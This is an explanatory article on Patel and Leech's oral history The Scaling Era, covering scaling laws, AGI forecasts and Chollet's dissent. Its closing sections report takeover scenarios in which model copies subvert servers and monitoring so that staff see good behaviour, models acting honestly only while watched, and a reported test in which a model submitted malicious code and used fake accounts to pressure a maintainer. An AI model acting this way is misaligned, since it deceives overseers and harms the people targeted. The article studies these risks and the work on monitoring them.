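# "The Scaling Era": Dwarkesh Patel's oral history of AI, 2019–2025

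## How the book was made and what it contains

*The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025* is a book by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel with the researcher Gavin Leech. It consists mainly of excerpts from Patel's interviews with heads of AI companies, researchers, economists and a few sceptics. Stripe Press, the publishing arm of the payments company Stripe, published it in 2025.

Scaling means improving AI by using larger models, more data and more computing power, with largely the same methods. In a few years it turned language models from curiosities into products that earn tens of billions of dollars. Patel keeps asking his guests how much further scaling can go, and in particular whether it leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks.

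### From The Lunar Society to AI

Patel recorded his first episode in his dormitory room in 2020, when he was 19 and studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He had written to Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, about three of Caplan's books, and then asked to interview him. Caplan's *My Dwarkesh Story* reprints the New York Times's account of these events. Caplan assumed that a podcast already existed, but Patel had not thought of a name for one, as he recalled in Mercury's *The future belongs to those who prepare like Dwarkesh Patel* (2024). He chose The Lunar Society, after the eighteenth-century Birmingham club where James Watt, Josiah Wedgwood and others met to discuss science and invention. Through Caplan, Patel reached other George Mason economists, including Tyler Cowen, who later gave him a grant. A former student of Caplan's sent Patel $10,000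 to continue for six months.

The podcast rarely covered AI at first. Its early page advertised economists, scientists and philosophers on "their big ideas", and in a typical episode the finance writer Byrne Hobart discussed economic stagnation. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a few months, according to *Between Hype and History*, a review essay on the book in American Affairs, Patel had published interviews with Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investors Marc Andreessen and Nat Friedman. The podcast Infinite Loops (2023) still introduced Patel that February as the host of The Lunar Society, his podcast's old name. In TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), he explained that he focuses on AI because thinking about it means thinking about a future society of "different kinds of beings", so no topic is irrelevant to it. That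 also explains why the book includes economists as well as people who work on language models.

Patel prepares for a week or two per guest, and before meeting Sutskever he programmed a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. He has never worked for an AI company, which American Affairs counts in his favour, but he is closer to the industry than that suggests. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode for the book's launch, he told his friends Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, both researchers at the AI company Anthropic, that the podcast's output comes from them "and a couple other people" feeding him ideas. Bricken and Douglas are also interviewed in the book. Patrick Collison, the co-founder of Stripe, had been a guest on the podcast too.

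### Cutting up the interviews

Arena's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence* puts the source material at more than a hundred hours of recorded conversation. Patel and Leech cut the transcripts into excerpts, lightly tidied the speech, and grouped the excerpts by subject, so that readers see several people address one question before moving to the next. Each chapter opens with an introduction by Patel and Leech, followed by about a dozen excerpts. In the first chapter, for instance, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei discusses why scaling works (page 23), followed by his co-founder Jared Kaplan (page 24), Sutskever (page 26), and the researcher Carl Shulman (page 27), who discusses what biological evolution might imply about the limits of intelligence.

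A short primer on machine learning comes before the eight chapters, whose one-word titles need some translation:

- **Scaling:** why larger models trained on more data do better.
- **Evals:** evaluations, the tests with which researchers measure what a model can do.
- **Internals:** how models work inside, and interpretability, the research that tries to work out what happens in a model when it produces an answer.
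- **Safety:** chiefly alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend.
- **Inputs:** the chips, electricity, data and money that training consumes.
- **Impact:** what AI may do to economies and to relations between states.
- **Explosion:** the idea of an intelligence explosion, very fast progress that would follow if AI did the research that improves AI.
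- **Timelines:** the interviewees' estimates of when AGI will arrive, which run from 2025 to 2040.

"Timelines" is the shortest chapter, at six pages. According to a footnote to its title, each interviewee uses a different definition of AGI, so the dates in the chapter are not strictly comparable.

Definitions and diagrams fill the wide margins. The idea came partly from listeners who, after the 2024 episode with Bricken and Douglas, wrote blog posts and made flashcards to explain terms that the three had left unexplained. Patel said at the launch that he wanted to do the same for every interview. The book has over 170 definitions and visualisations, according to the publisher's description. Leech wrote in a November 2025 note on the book's Goodreads page that it has 140 definitions.

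Leech had been head of research at the podcast. He has a doctorate in AI from Bristol and co-founded Arb Research, a consultancy that does commissioned research and forecasting, according to the Foresight Institute's *Gavin Leech*. The bookseller ebook.de lists him as the book's editor, though he speaks of having written it. In Pathways to Progress' *What a Single AI Benchmark Result Actually Costs*, a conversation with a reading group in February 2026, he said one aim of the book was to suggest that people should largely take the AI companies "at their word" when they say they mean to build a system that improves itself and solves nearly every other problem. This is a more definite position than the anthology format implies. He wrote on Goodreads that the words "oral history" in the subtitle serve as a "protective amulet", an admission of modesty.

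Apple's bookshop dates the digital edition to 25 March 2025, and the 248-page hardcover followed on 8 October. Some catalogues give July dates, which probably go back to an earlier plan, since a trade listing under the title *Oral History of the Scaling Era* announced a paperback for 29 July. Although the subtitle extends to 2025, the text stops at November 2024. It was therefore eleven months old when the hardcover came out, and OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in the meantime.

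An appendix reprints essays by other writers. One, according to Arena, is "The Bitter Lesson" by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In his note, Leech names two more writers, Gwern Branwen and Nostalgebraist, who became known online under pseudonyms, and says the book is one of their first appearances with a trade publisher. He does not give the titles of their essays, but they are most likely Branwen's "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020) and Nostalgebraist's "chinchilla's wild implications" (2022), each writer's best-known essay on scaling.

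### Who is in it

Arena counts about a dozen and a half interviewees and American Affairs about twenty. Publisher, reviewers, readers and the authors between them name fifteen who fit the cutoff:

| Interviewee | Who they are | Who places them in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Publisher, American Affairs |
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and head of Google DeepMind | Publisher, Patel |
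| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder of OpenAI | Publisher, American Affairs |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | Publisher, Arena |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Publisher |
| Jared Kaplan | Physicist, co-founder of Anthropic | Publisher, Patel, Arena |
| Ajeya Cotra | Research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy | Publisher, Leech |
| Carl Shulman | Researcher, adviser to Open Philanthropy | Arena, American Affairs |
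| Tyler Cowen | Economist at George Mason University | Arena, Patel |
| Sholto Douglas | AI researcher | Arena, Patel |
| Trenton Bricken | AI researcher | Patel |
| François Chollet | Creator of the ARC-AGI benchmark | American Affairs |
| Gwern Branwen | Pseudonymous essayist | Patel, Goodreads readers |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Former OpenAI researcher | Goodreads readers |
| John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | Leech only |

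Two of the book's interviews had never appeared before. The publisher says they were Cotra's and Kaplan's, while Leech wrote on Goodreads that they were Cotra's and Schulman's. The evidence favours Kaplan, because Patel named him at the launch as one of the two unreleased interviews, and the podcast had already carried a long conversation with Schulman in May 2024. Schulman's place in the list depends on Leech's remark. Though partly wrong, it suggests that Schulman is somewhere in the book, since Leech is unlikely to have confused Kaplan with someone who wasn't in it.

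Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, is probably not in the book. American Affairs lists him among the subjects in its opening paragraphs but cites no page for him. Patel published his interview with Nadella in February 2025, three months after the cutoff, and the publisher, which advertises Zuckerberg, would probably have advertised Nadella too. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, may or may not be in the book. Patel interviewed both in October 2023, and the reviewers' totals leave room for three to five more people, but neither the publisher nor the two reviews name either man.

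Branwen's interview is unusual for an oral history. According to his *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he met Patel in person in August 2024, but the public episode was a re-enactment because he did not want his voice or face published.

### Scaling as history, and the formula behind it

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Researchers call the model's average prediction error its loss. Compute is the amount of calculation training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions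 or multiplications. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The period in the book's title opens with "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, posted on his website on 13 March 2019, according to Neuron Makers' *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over seventy years of AI research, he saw researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a task into a program. This was satisfying and helped for a while, but then a general method that used more computation overtook it. Chess is the standard example, used both by Sutton and in Economist Writing Every Day's *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026). Brute-force search on special hardware beat the programs into which people had put chess knowledge.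 The lesson is bitter because researchers would rather their insight had mattered more. Sutton argued from past cases, so his essay gave no way to calculate what the next tenfold increase in compute would achieve.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues supplied that in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), work they did largely at OpenAI. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that loss fell along smooth curves, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Such a curve is a scaling law: a measured formula that predicts how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data or model size grows. For compute it reads

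L(C) = (C₀/C)^α, with α about 0.05,

where L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant that the researchers fitted to their measurements. To see what ten times the compute does, divide the new loss by the old one. The constant cancels, and what remains is 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Loss falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes another 11% off what is left, and so on, so that halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, about a million times as much.

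Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. An 11% cut, from 3.0 to 2.67, raises the typical probability on the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean) from about 5% to about 7%. That is a poor result for ten times the compute, unless small gains in prediction bring large gains in ability, and the formula can't show whether they do. It also assumes that model size and data grow along with compute, and it cannot hold forever, because no reader could predict everything that people write.

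GPT-3 publicly tested the idea of scaling, with over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 (2019) and much the same design. In a passage from the book that a Goodreads reader copied out, Branwen says he regarded it as the crucial test. If scaling was bogus, the paper on GPT-3 should have been unimpressive. He was convinced by the chart of few-shot learning, the ability to do a new task after seeing a handful of examples in the prompt. He recalls that others on Twitter dismissed the model because it did not hold the record on standard tests, which made him angry enough to write his essay.

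Kaplan's team had advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher for the same training compute. This meant that companies could run short of data, which is one reason the book has a chapter on inputs.

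Patel opens his first chapter by asking why the curves are so regular. Amodei answers, "we still don't know". Kaplan offers a mathematical picture based on data manifolds, which he worked out with Utkarsh Sharma in 2020. If real data, despite their apparent variety, lie close to a surface with a limited number of dimensions, a model with more parameters can divide this surface into smaller patches and make a smaller error on each. The more dimensions the surface has, the more patches a given improvement requires, so one would expect a low exponent such as 0.05 for something as varied as written language.

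## Whether scaling would lead to AGI, and when

In August 2023, Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* that researchers can predict the loss of a larger model, sometimes to several significant figures, but that it is much harder to predict when a model will learn a specific ability, such as adding or writing code. He compared this to the weather, which is easier to predict on average than on a particular day.

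Sudden jumps may hide steady progress, though. Amodei described how the probability a model assigns to the correct answer to an addition problem climbs from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model gets the answer right. If this is common, a model that still fails a task every time may be slowly learning it. This is probably one reason people who had watched several generations of models were more confident than outsiders.

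### What has to be added to scale

Patel asked Amodei what explanation he would give if scaling stopped short of human level. Amodei mentioned a shortage of data or compute, but his preferred explanation was a flaw in the training objective. The tokens that decide whether a difficult program works are rare, and in pretraining the common ones could outweigh them. He did not expect scaling to stop short, because the things models could not do no longer seemed to him different in kind from the things they could. He had also underestimated scaling before. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 had learned so much of language that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, might bring more improvement than a larger model, but larger models kept improving.

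In March 2023 Patel put a different objection to Sutskever, that a model trained to predict human writing can match people but not surpass them. According to the transcript on the podcast app Metacast, Sutskever disagreed, arguing that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. He said a user could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, and the model could extrapolate to that person even if nobody like that exists. On this argument, training on human writing doesn't in principle limit a model to the human level, but it remains unclear how much text or compute a model would need to pass that level. Sutskever thought it "quite likely" that AGI would take a somewhat different form, probably one that brought back older ideas.

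DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told Patel in February 2024 that how far scaling goes is an empirical question, and that about half of his company's effort went into inventing new methods. He expected the final system to combine a large model with a planning search on top. His co-founder Shane Legg said in October 2023, in Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder) — 2028 AGI, superhuman alignment, new architectures*, that models lacked two things. The first was episodic memory. Models had a context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, and parameters, which training changes slowly, but nothing in between that would let them learn a name today and recall it tomorrow. The second was search. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo found its most famous move by exploring an option that looked unlikely, and Legg doubted that a model could truly go beyond its training data without something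 similar.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, called such additions "unhobbling" in June 2024, in Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner — 2027 AGI, China/US super-intelligence race, & the return of history*. GPT-4 could reason for a few hundred tokens, which he equated with about three minutes of human thought. A model that stayed coherent for a few million tokens would have the equivalent of months of working time. He guessed that researchers would need between six months and three years to achieve this. Three months after the interview, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

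Hardly any of these interviewees claimed that larger models alone would be enough for AGI. They thought the missing part was tractable, but François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought it was the whole problem.

### Chollet's dissent

Chollet's test, ARC, consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. A few pairs of grids demonstrate a rule, and the solver has to work it out and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what a young child knows about objects, counting and symmetry, and each is new, so memory helps little. In Patel's June 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet said that ordinary people scored about 85%.

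Chollet said that people use "reasoning" for two different things. One is recalling a template and applying it to new numbers, and the other is putting together a new procedure for a problem the solver has no template for. When Patel offered a school problem about the ages of thirty pupils as an example of reasoning, Chollet replied that recall was enough to solve it. Training on more text gives a model more templates. In Chollet's terms, this raises its skill but not its intelligence, which he defined as the ability to master any new problem quickly from very little data.

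Patel asked why recall would not be enough if training covered nearly everything. Chollet answered that the world changes every day and the number of possible tasks is infinite. Patel's better counterexample was Google's Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a grammar book and dictionary in its prompt. That looks like learning something new from little data, at least within one conversation.

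At the time, the best language-model entry on ARC scored 35%. Its developer had trained a small model on millions of generated puzzles and retrained it on each test puzzle during the test. Without this retraining, such models got 1 or 2%. Chollet concluded that language models lacked the ability to adapt while solving a problem, and he was "pretty skeptical" that one would reach 80% within a year.

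In December 2024, six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more compute. Writing for the ARC Prize, Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before, which was the condition he had given Patel for changing his mind. He still did not consider it AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles. His forecast was wrong, but his diagnosis held up better. GPT-4o, after years of larger pretraining, had scored only about 5%. The gain came from training models to reason and letting them do so for longer, which worked sooner than he had forecast.

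He and his colleagues published a harder version in March 2025, on which leading models at first scored in single digits. By that December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed 50%. The first version had lasted five years, so new tests of this kind now seem to last much less time. For a third version, they used small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover.

### The dates and what they refer to

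Some interviewees declined to give a date for the book's timelines chapter, according to American Affairs. The review calls the chapter an "apples-to-apples comparison", but the footnote about differing definitions contradicts this, and the podcast transcripts show by how much the definitions differ. Legg gave the clearest definition of the four, though his interview may not be in the book.

| Person and interview | Claim | What the claim refers to |
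|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | "two or three years" | A model that seems like "a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation |
| Legg, October 2023 | "a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028" | A machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do |
| Hassabis, February 2024 | Would not be surprised by "AGI-like systems within the next decade" | He gave no definition with the date |
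| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 2027–28 | "Almost" a "drop-in remote worker", as smart as the smartest experts |

A chatbot that converses well on any subject for an hour but has forgotten everything the next day would meet Amodei's description but not Legg's, because people can typically remember what they learned yesterday. Legg would also want testers to search for tasks that people can do and the machine cannot, and to stop only when they find none. The chatbot could not serve as Aschenbrenner's remote worker either, since it could not carry a project from one week to the next. The earliest date in the book's chapter, 2025, may well be Amodei's, as it is two years after his interview. If so, it refers to the easiest of these thresholds.

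Amodei had warned at the time that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. A laboratory gains little from an assistant that is better than the average person if it needs one that speeds up its thousand best experts, and companies take time to fit a new tool into their work.

### Kaplan's estimate

Kaplan attached a quantity of compute to AGI. In the book, according to Arena, he puts the necessary training run at 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP and expects it by 2030, with a 10 to 30% chance that he is "just kind of nuts". By outside estimates GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Patel said in mid-2025 on the podcast Limitless that the compute for the largest models grows about fourfold a year. If it continues to do so,

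compute in year t = 2 × 10^25 × 4^(t − 2023).

Reaching 10^29 takes a 5,000-fold increase. At fourfold growth a year, that takes about 6.1 years, which gives a date of 2029. Reaching 10^30 takes 7.8 years, or until about 2031. Kaplan's 2030 lies between the two. The dates are fairly sensitive to the growth rate. Aschenbrenner used half an order of magnitude a year, about 3.2-fold, which moves them to 2030 and 2032.

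The formula gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025 and 1.3 × 10^27 for 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025 used about 5 × 10^26, slightly ahead of the growth the formula projects. AI companies seldom publish these figures, so the size of the training runs behind the 2026 models is uncertain.

None of this shows that 10^29 FLOP would produce AGI. Under the scaling law for compute, a 5,000-fold increase lowers the loss by only about a third. Estimates based on biology vary enormously. Patel cited 10^24 FLOP for what a brain does between birth and age 18, and 10^40 for the evolution that produced the brain. GPT-4 had already exceeded the lifetime estimate. Kaplan's number is at least ten billion times smaller than the evolution estimate, so it is plausible only if training a model is much more like a lifetime of learning than like evolution.

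The growth may also stop too early. Patel expected training to exhaust the available energy, advanced chip production and share of the economy by 2028, or 2030 at the latest. Fourfold growth until 2028 would yield 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a fifth of Kaplan's lower figure. Better algorithms could make up the difference. In the abstract for a seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), Aschenbrenner put their contribution at another half an order of magnitude a year, equivalent to a thousandfold increase in compute over six years.

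Aschenbrenner was far more optimistic about the physical limits than Zuckerberg, who had told Patel that energy would hold progress back. Aschenbrenner forecast a one-gigawatt training cluster in 2026, costing tens of billions of dollars, a ten-gigawatt cluster in 2028, when he expected "true AGI", and a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030, using more than 20% of US electricity production. He also expected total AI investment to reach a trillion dollars by 2027. The investment forecast is close to being met. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) gives plans for 2026 that add up to as much as $740 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone. That figure covers all their capital spending, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone will build a single cluster on the scale he described.

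### From the plateau of 2025 to the proofs of 2026

By the time the hardcover appeared, many observers thought scaling had stopped producing large gains. GPT-5 had disappointed them in August 2025. According to American Affairs, critics took it as proof that AI progress was stalling, but the mood changed again within months, after Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out. Patel had become more cautious even before GPT-5. He told Limitless that pretraining seemed to be "plateauing", citing GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI had withdrawn because it did not justify its cost.

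His main, more practical reason was that models do not learn on the job. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get them to rewrite transcripts and pick out clips, and he still employed people to do it. A model loses any corrections when the session ends, so it cannot improve the way a person who does the job badly in the first week can. He argued that longer context windows would not solve this because a standard model compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the compute. He thought an AI might be able to do his taxes by 2028 and guessed 2032 for one that learns on the job as a person does. In July 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%.

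Sutskever went further that November, telling Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, because another hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything. He called his new company, Safe Superintelligence, "squarely an age of research company" and estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets his remarks as undermining the case that language models will scale to AGI. His view had changed less than that suggests. In 2023 he already expected AGI to take a different form, but he had since become more doubtful about how far the existing method would go before AGI arrived.

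The plateau did not last. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI's published record of how well its base models predict unseen code to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Patel's remark about pretraining therefore looks wrong, at least for OpenAI, but Sutskever's view is harder to dismiss on this evidence. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, so better methods or data have probably contributed a good deal, and finding those takes research.

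Mathematics changed even more. In 2023 Amodei said that models were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems and made "really dumb mistakes". *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by djbinder on the forum LessWrong (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. This is very hard to explain as the recall of templates. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, cites the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz's judgement that the proof contains a completely new construction. The evidence is weaker on efficiency, which Chollet's definition of intelligence also requires. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked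 for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Search on that scale fits Legg's account of creativity rather well.

### Whether Amodei's date kept moving

Amodei returned to Patel's podcast in early 2026 for the episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel told him that the 2023 forecast had been right, since a model could now pass for an educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel was still disappointed, because he had imagined that such a system would automate large parts of white-collar work.

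By then Amodei had set a much higher threshold, a "country of geniuses in a data center". Its members would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and could use the same computer interfaces as people who work online. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expected this in 2026, or maybe 2027. In early 2026 he said it clearly did not exist yet. He was 90% confident that it would within ten years and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years.

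Critics who say that his "two or three years" keeps moving are confusing two forecasts. The first came true. The second has slipped from 2026 or 2027 to somewhere between 2027 and early 2029, though he had said that he might be off by a year or two. The mathematics of 2026 meets part of his description in one field, but it does not settle whether a model can do everything else on the list. Some forecasts from outside the companies have been too pessimistic about the pace of progress. A contributor to the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that in 2023 a group of AI experts expected simple Python programming to remain out of reach until 2025, though models could probably already do it when the experts were asked.

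His claim about scaling is harder to test. He told Patel he still holds his 2017 hypothesis that only a few things matter, including compute, broad data and an objective that can keep scaling. Reinforcement learning now counts as such an objective, and he said its results improve with training much as pretraining's did. Patel objected that nobody has published a general scaling law for it. Because the hypothesis allows new objectives to be added, it can accommodate most of what Chollet or Legg said was missing, so the success of reasoning models is not strong evidence for either side.

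The two also disagreed about learning on the job. Patel remained sceptical that AI would change the world much without it. Amodei replied that a context window of a million tokens already amounts to days of human learning, that longer windows are an engineering problem, and that his company might solve the rest within a year or two. Coding agents were evidence for his view, since they can read a whole codebase at the start of a task. Patel answered that few other jobs have everything written down in one place.

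### Forecasts that are not due yet

Hassabis's forecast has barely changed. In 2024 he recalled that he and his co-founders had planned DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project and said it was on track, which implies AGI in 2030. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) he still expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 possible. His forecast to Patel is nearly impossible to score, though, because "AGI-like" has no clear meaning and he said only that he wouldn't be surprised.

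Legg has been consistent for even longer. In 2011 he published a log-normal distribution for human-level AI with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. If years are counted from 2011, its median is about 2027, within about a year of what he told Patel twelve years later. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* reports that he still gives a 50% chance by 2028 but now applies it to "minimal AGI", with full AGI three to six years later. This is nearly the same forecast, because minimal AGI, an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, is almost exactly what he called AGI in 2023. Full AGI adds exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The proofs of 2026 suggest that this order may be wrong, with some exceptional achievements arriving before AI can handle all the ordinary tasks.

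Aschenbrenner forecast the AI remote worker for 2027 or 2028, and Kaplan forecast the training run by 2030. Legg joked that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, though he had only put the chance of AGI at 50%. He has a point, because a single outcome cannot prove a 50% forecast right or wrong.

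## What the interviewees expected of alignment and of AI that improves AI

Patel's guests disagreed even more about what would follow AGI than about when it would arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it would kill everyone, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected slightly faster economic growth. Much of their disagreement is about whether people could control such a system and whether it would quickly build a better one.

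### Yudkowsky's case for death by default

Yudkowsky spoke to Patel in March 2023, the day after TIME published his call for a halt to large training runs. His argument has five steps:

1. Training rewards what a system does, which leaves open what it wants. A model that predicts a kind person's words need not be kind, just as an actor doesn't turn into the character.
2. What the system ends up wanting only partly overlaps with what its makers rewarded, and the overlap shrinks as it gets smarter and has more options. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, and they invented contraception.
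3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so a capable system will seek power even if it doesn't value it for its own sake.
4. For most goals, the best possible state of the world has no people in it.
5. There is no second attempt. Developers can test an alignment method only on a system too weak to kill them, and then have to rely on it for one that is strong enough.

Patel disputed the analogy with evolution, arguing that most people still want children even though they live in a world very different from the one they evolved in. Yudkowsky answered that nobody has yet offered them healthier, smarter children made without DNA. Patel admitted that he would accept that offer, which helps Yudkowsky's argument.

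His objection to Yudkowsky's confidence was stronger. If nobody knows what is going on inside these models, Yudkowsky doesn't know either, and that ignorance is a reason for caution rather than near-certainty of disaster. Yudkowsky allowed that training on human text might make a good outcome ten times as likely, but said the chance would still be almost zero. The five steps don't justify a probability that low. Each is a claim about what most systems would do, and Yudkowsky gave no way to estimate how many would be exceptions.

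Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models on human ratings, doubted the fourth step. In October 2023 he told Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that he put the chance that AI would kill people after taking over at about 50%. He argued that an AI could take nearly all human power and property, and with them people's control of their future, while killing only a small fraction of people. Keeping the rest alive might take a billionth of its resources, and if it had thousands of different goals, one of them would quite likely involve leaving people alone. He added that the AI could not be sure it wasn't inside a simulation run by humans who reward systems that spare them.

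Yudkowsky conceded one forecasting error. Making models larger had taken GPT-4 further than he expected, and AI was staying near human level for longer than he had pictured. Patel thought near-human systems could help solve alignment, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Yudkowsky called this the nightmare application. He argued that a laboratory can check a predicted protein structure with crystallography, but nobody can check in advance whether an alignment method will hold for a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. He pointed out that effective altruists had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano, even though both of them were human and honest.

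### Where a takeover could be stopped

Carl Shulman was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, although he described a takeover in more detail. In the scenario he gave Patel in June 2023, an AI company uses many copies of a model to write its code, run its experiments and check one another's work. If the copies share an aim that people would reject, they first subvert the company's servers and monitoring, so that staff go on seeing good behaviour. They turn to force or threats later, when they control enough computers, equipment or human helpers that discovery no longer matters.

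This order gives people time to act. While monitoring still works, developers can stage apparent chances to cheat and see whether a model takes them. They can also train detectors on known lies. For a conspiracy to work, a very large number of copies have to keep cooperating, and developers can reward any copy that exposes the others. Most of these opportunities come while AI is already useful for research but would still lose an open conflict.

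Christiano's scenario is the best objection to this, because people in it might notice the problem and do nothing. He expected companies and armies to hand more and more work to AI because their rivals were doing so, until people needed AI's help to understand most of what was happening. A country that then caught its systems misbehaving could hardly switch them off in the middle of a war. He thought some people would side with the AI, and that a fair number would accept a risk of takeover in the tens of percent.

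### Amodei's X-ray

In his August 2023 interview, Dario Amodei said alignment would be far easier with an oracle that could scan a model and tell what it would do in every situation. He thought interpretability research was the closest thing to one, but nowhere near ready. He wanted something like an X-ray, which would show whether a model's plans differed greatly from how it presented itself, without having to explain every detail. He worried about a model that resembled a psychopath, charming on the surface and dark inside.

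Patel asked what alignment training changes in a model psychologically, and whether it creates new goals or drives. "We really have very little idea what we're talking about," Amodei replied. He wanted to replace words like "goals" and "drives" with descriptions of which circuits training had strengthened or weakened. This explains why he considered interpretability so important. Tests of behaviour cannot easily distinguish an honest model from one that acts honestly while people are watching, and Yudkowsky's argument starts from that difficulty.

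Yudkowsky had already objected in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that training a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts partly removes them and partly makes them harder to detect. Christiano told Patel he thought a lie detector would more likely than not work, because developers can look inside a model, copy it and rewind it as often as they like. He made an exception for a model that training had selected for lying well, and warned that developers could select for this by accident. Interpretability is therefore most reliable when developers use it only to test a model and not to train it.

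In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He has since asked for more time. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026), Amodei's newest essay, the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", sets out what AI legislation should contain.

### How the models of 2026 behave

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano used the case. In 2023 he had described how this could happen when a model trained to get high scores learns to look for whatever scores well, including deception. He called the examples from GPT-4 weak and thought, correctly, that the next generation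 might supply compelling ones.

AISI replayed the scenario for its October 2026 post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, though the model often labelled such an attack harmful when asked separately. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's first step, since the model could state what people would object to and did it anyway. It is much weaker evidence for extinction, because the model was pursuing its assigned task and AISI says no harm resulted. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

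Monitoring is meant to catch such behaviour, but it is getting harder. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which one AI reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. In the paper behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this method depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

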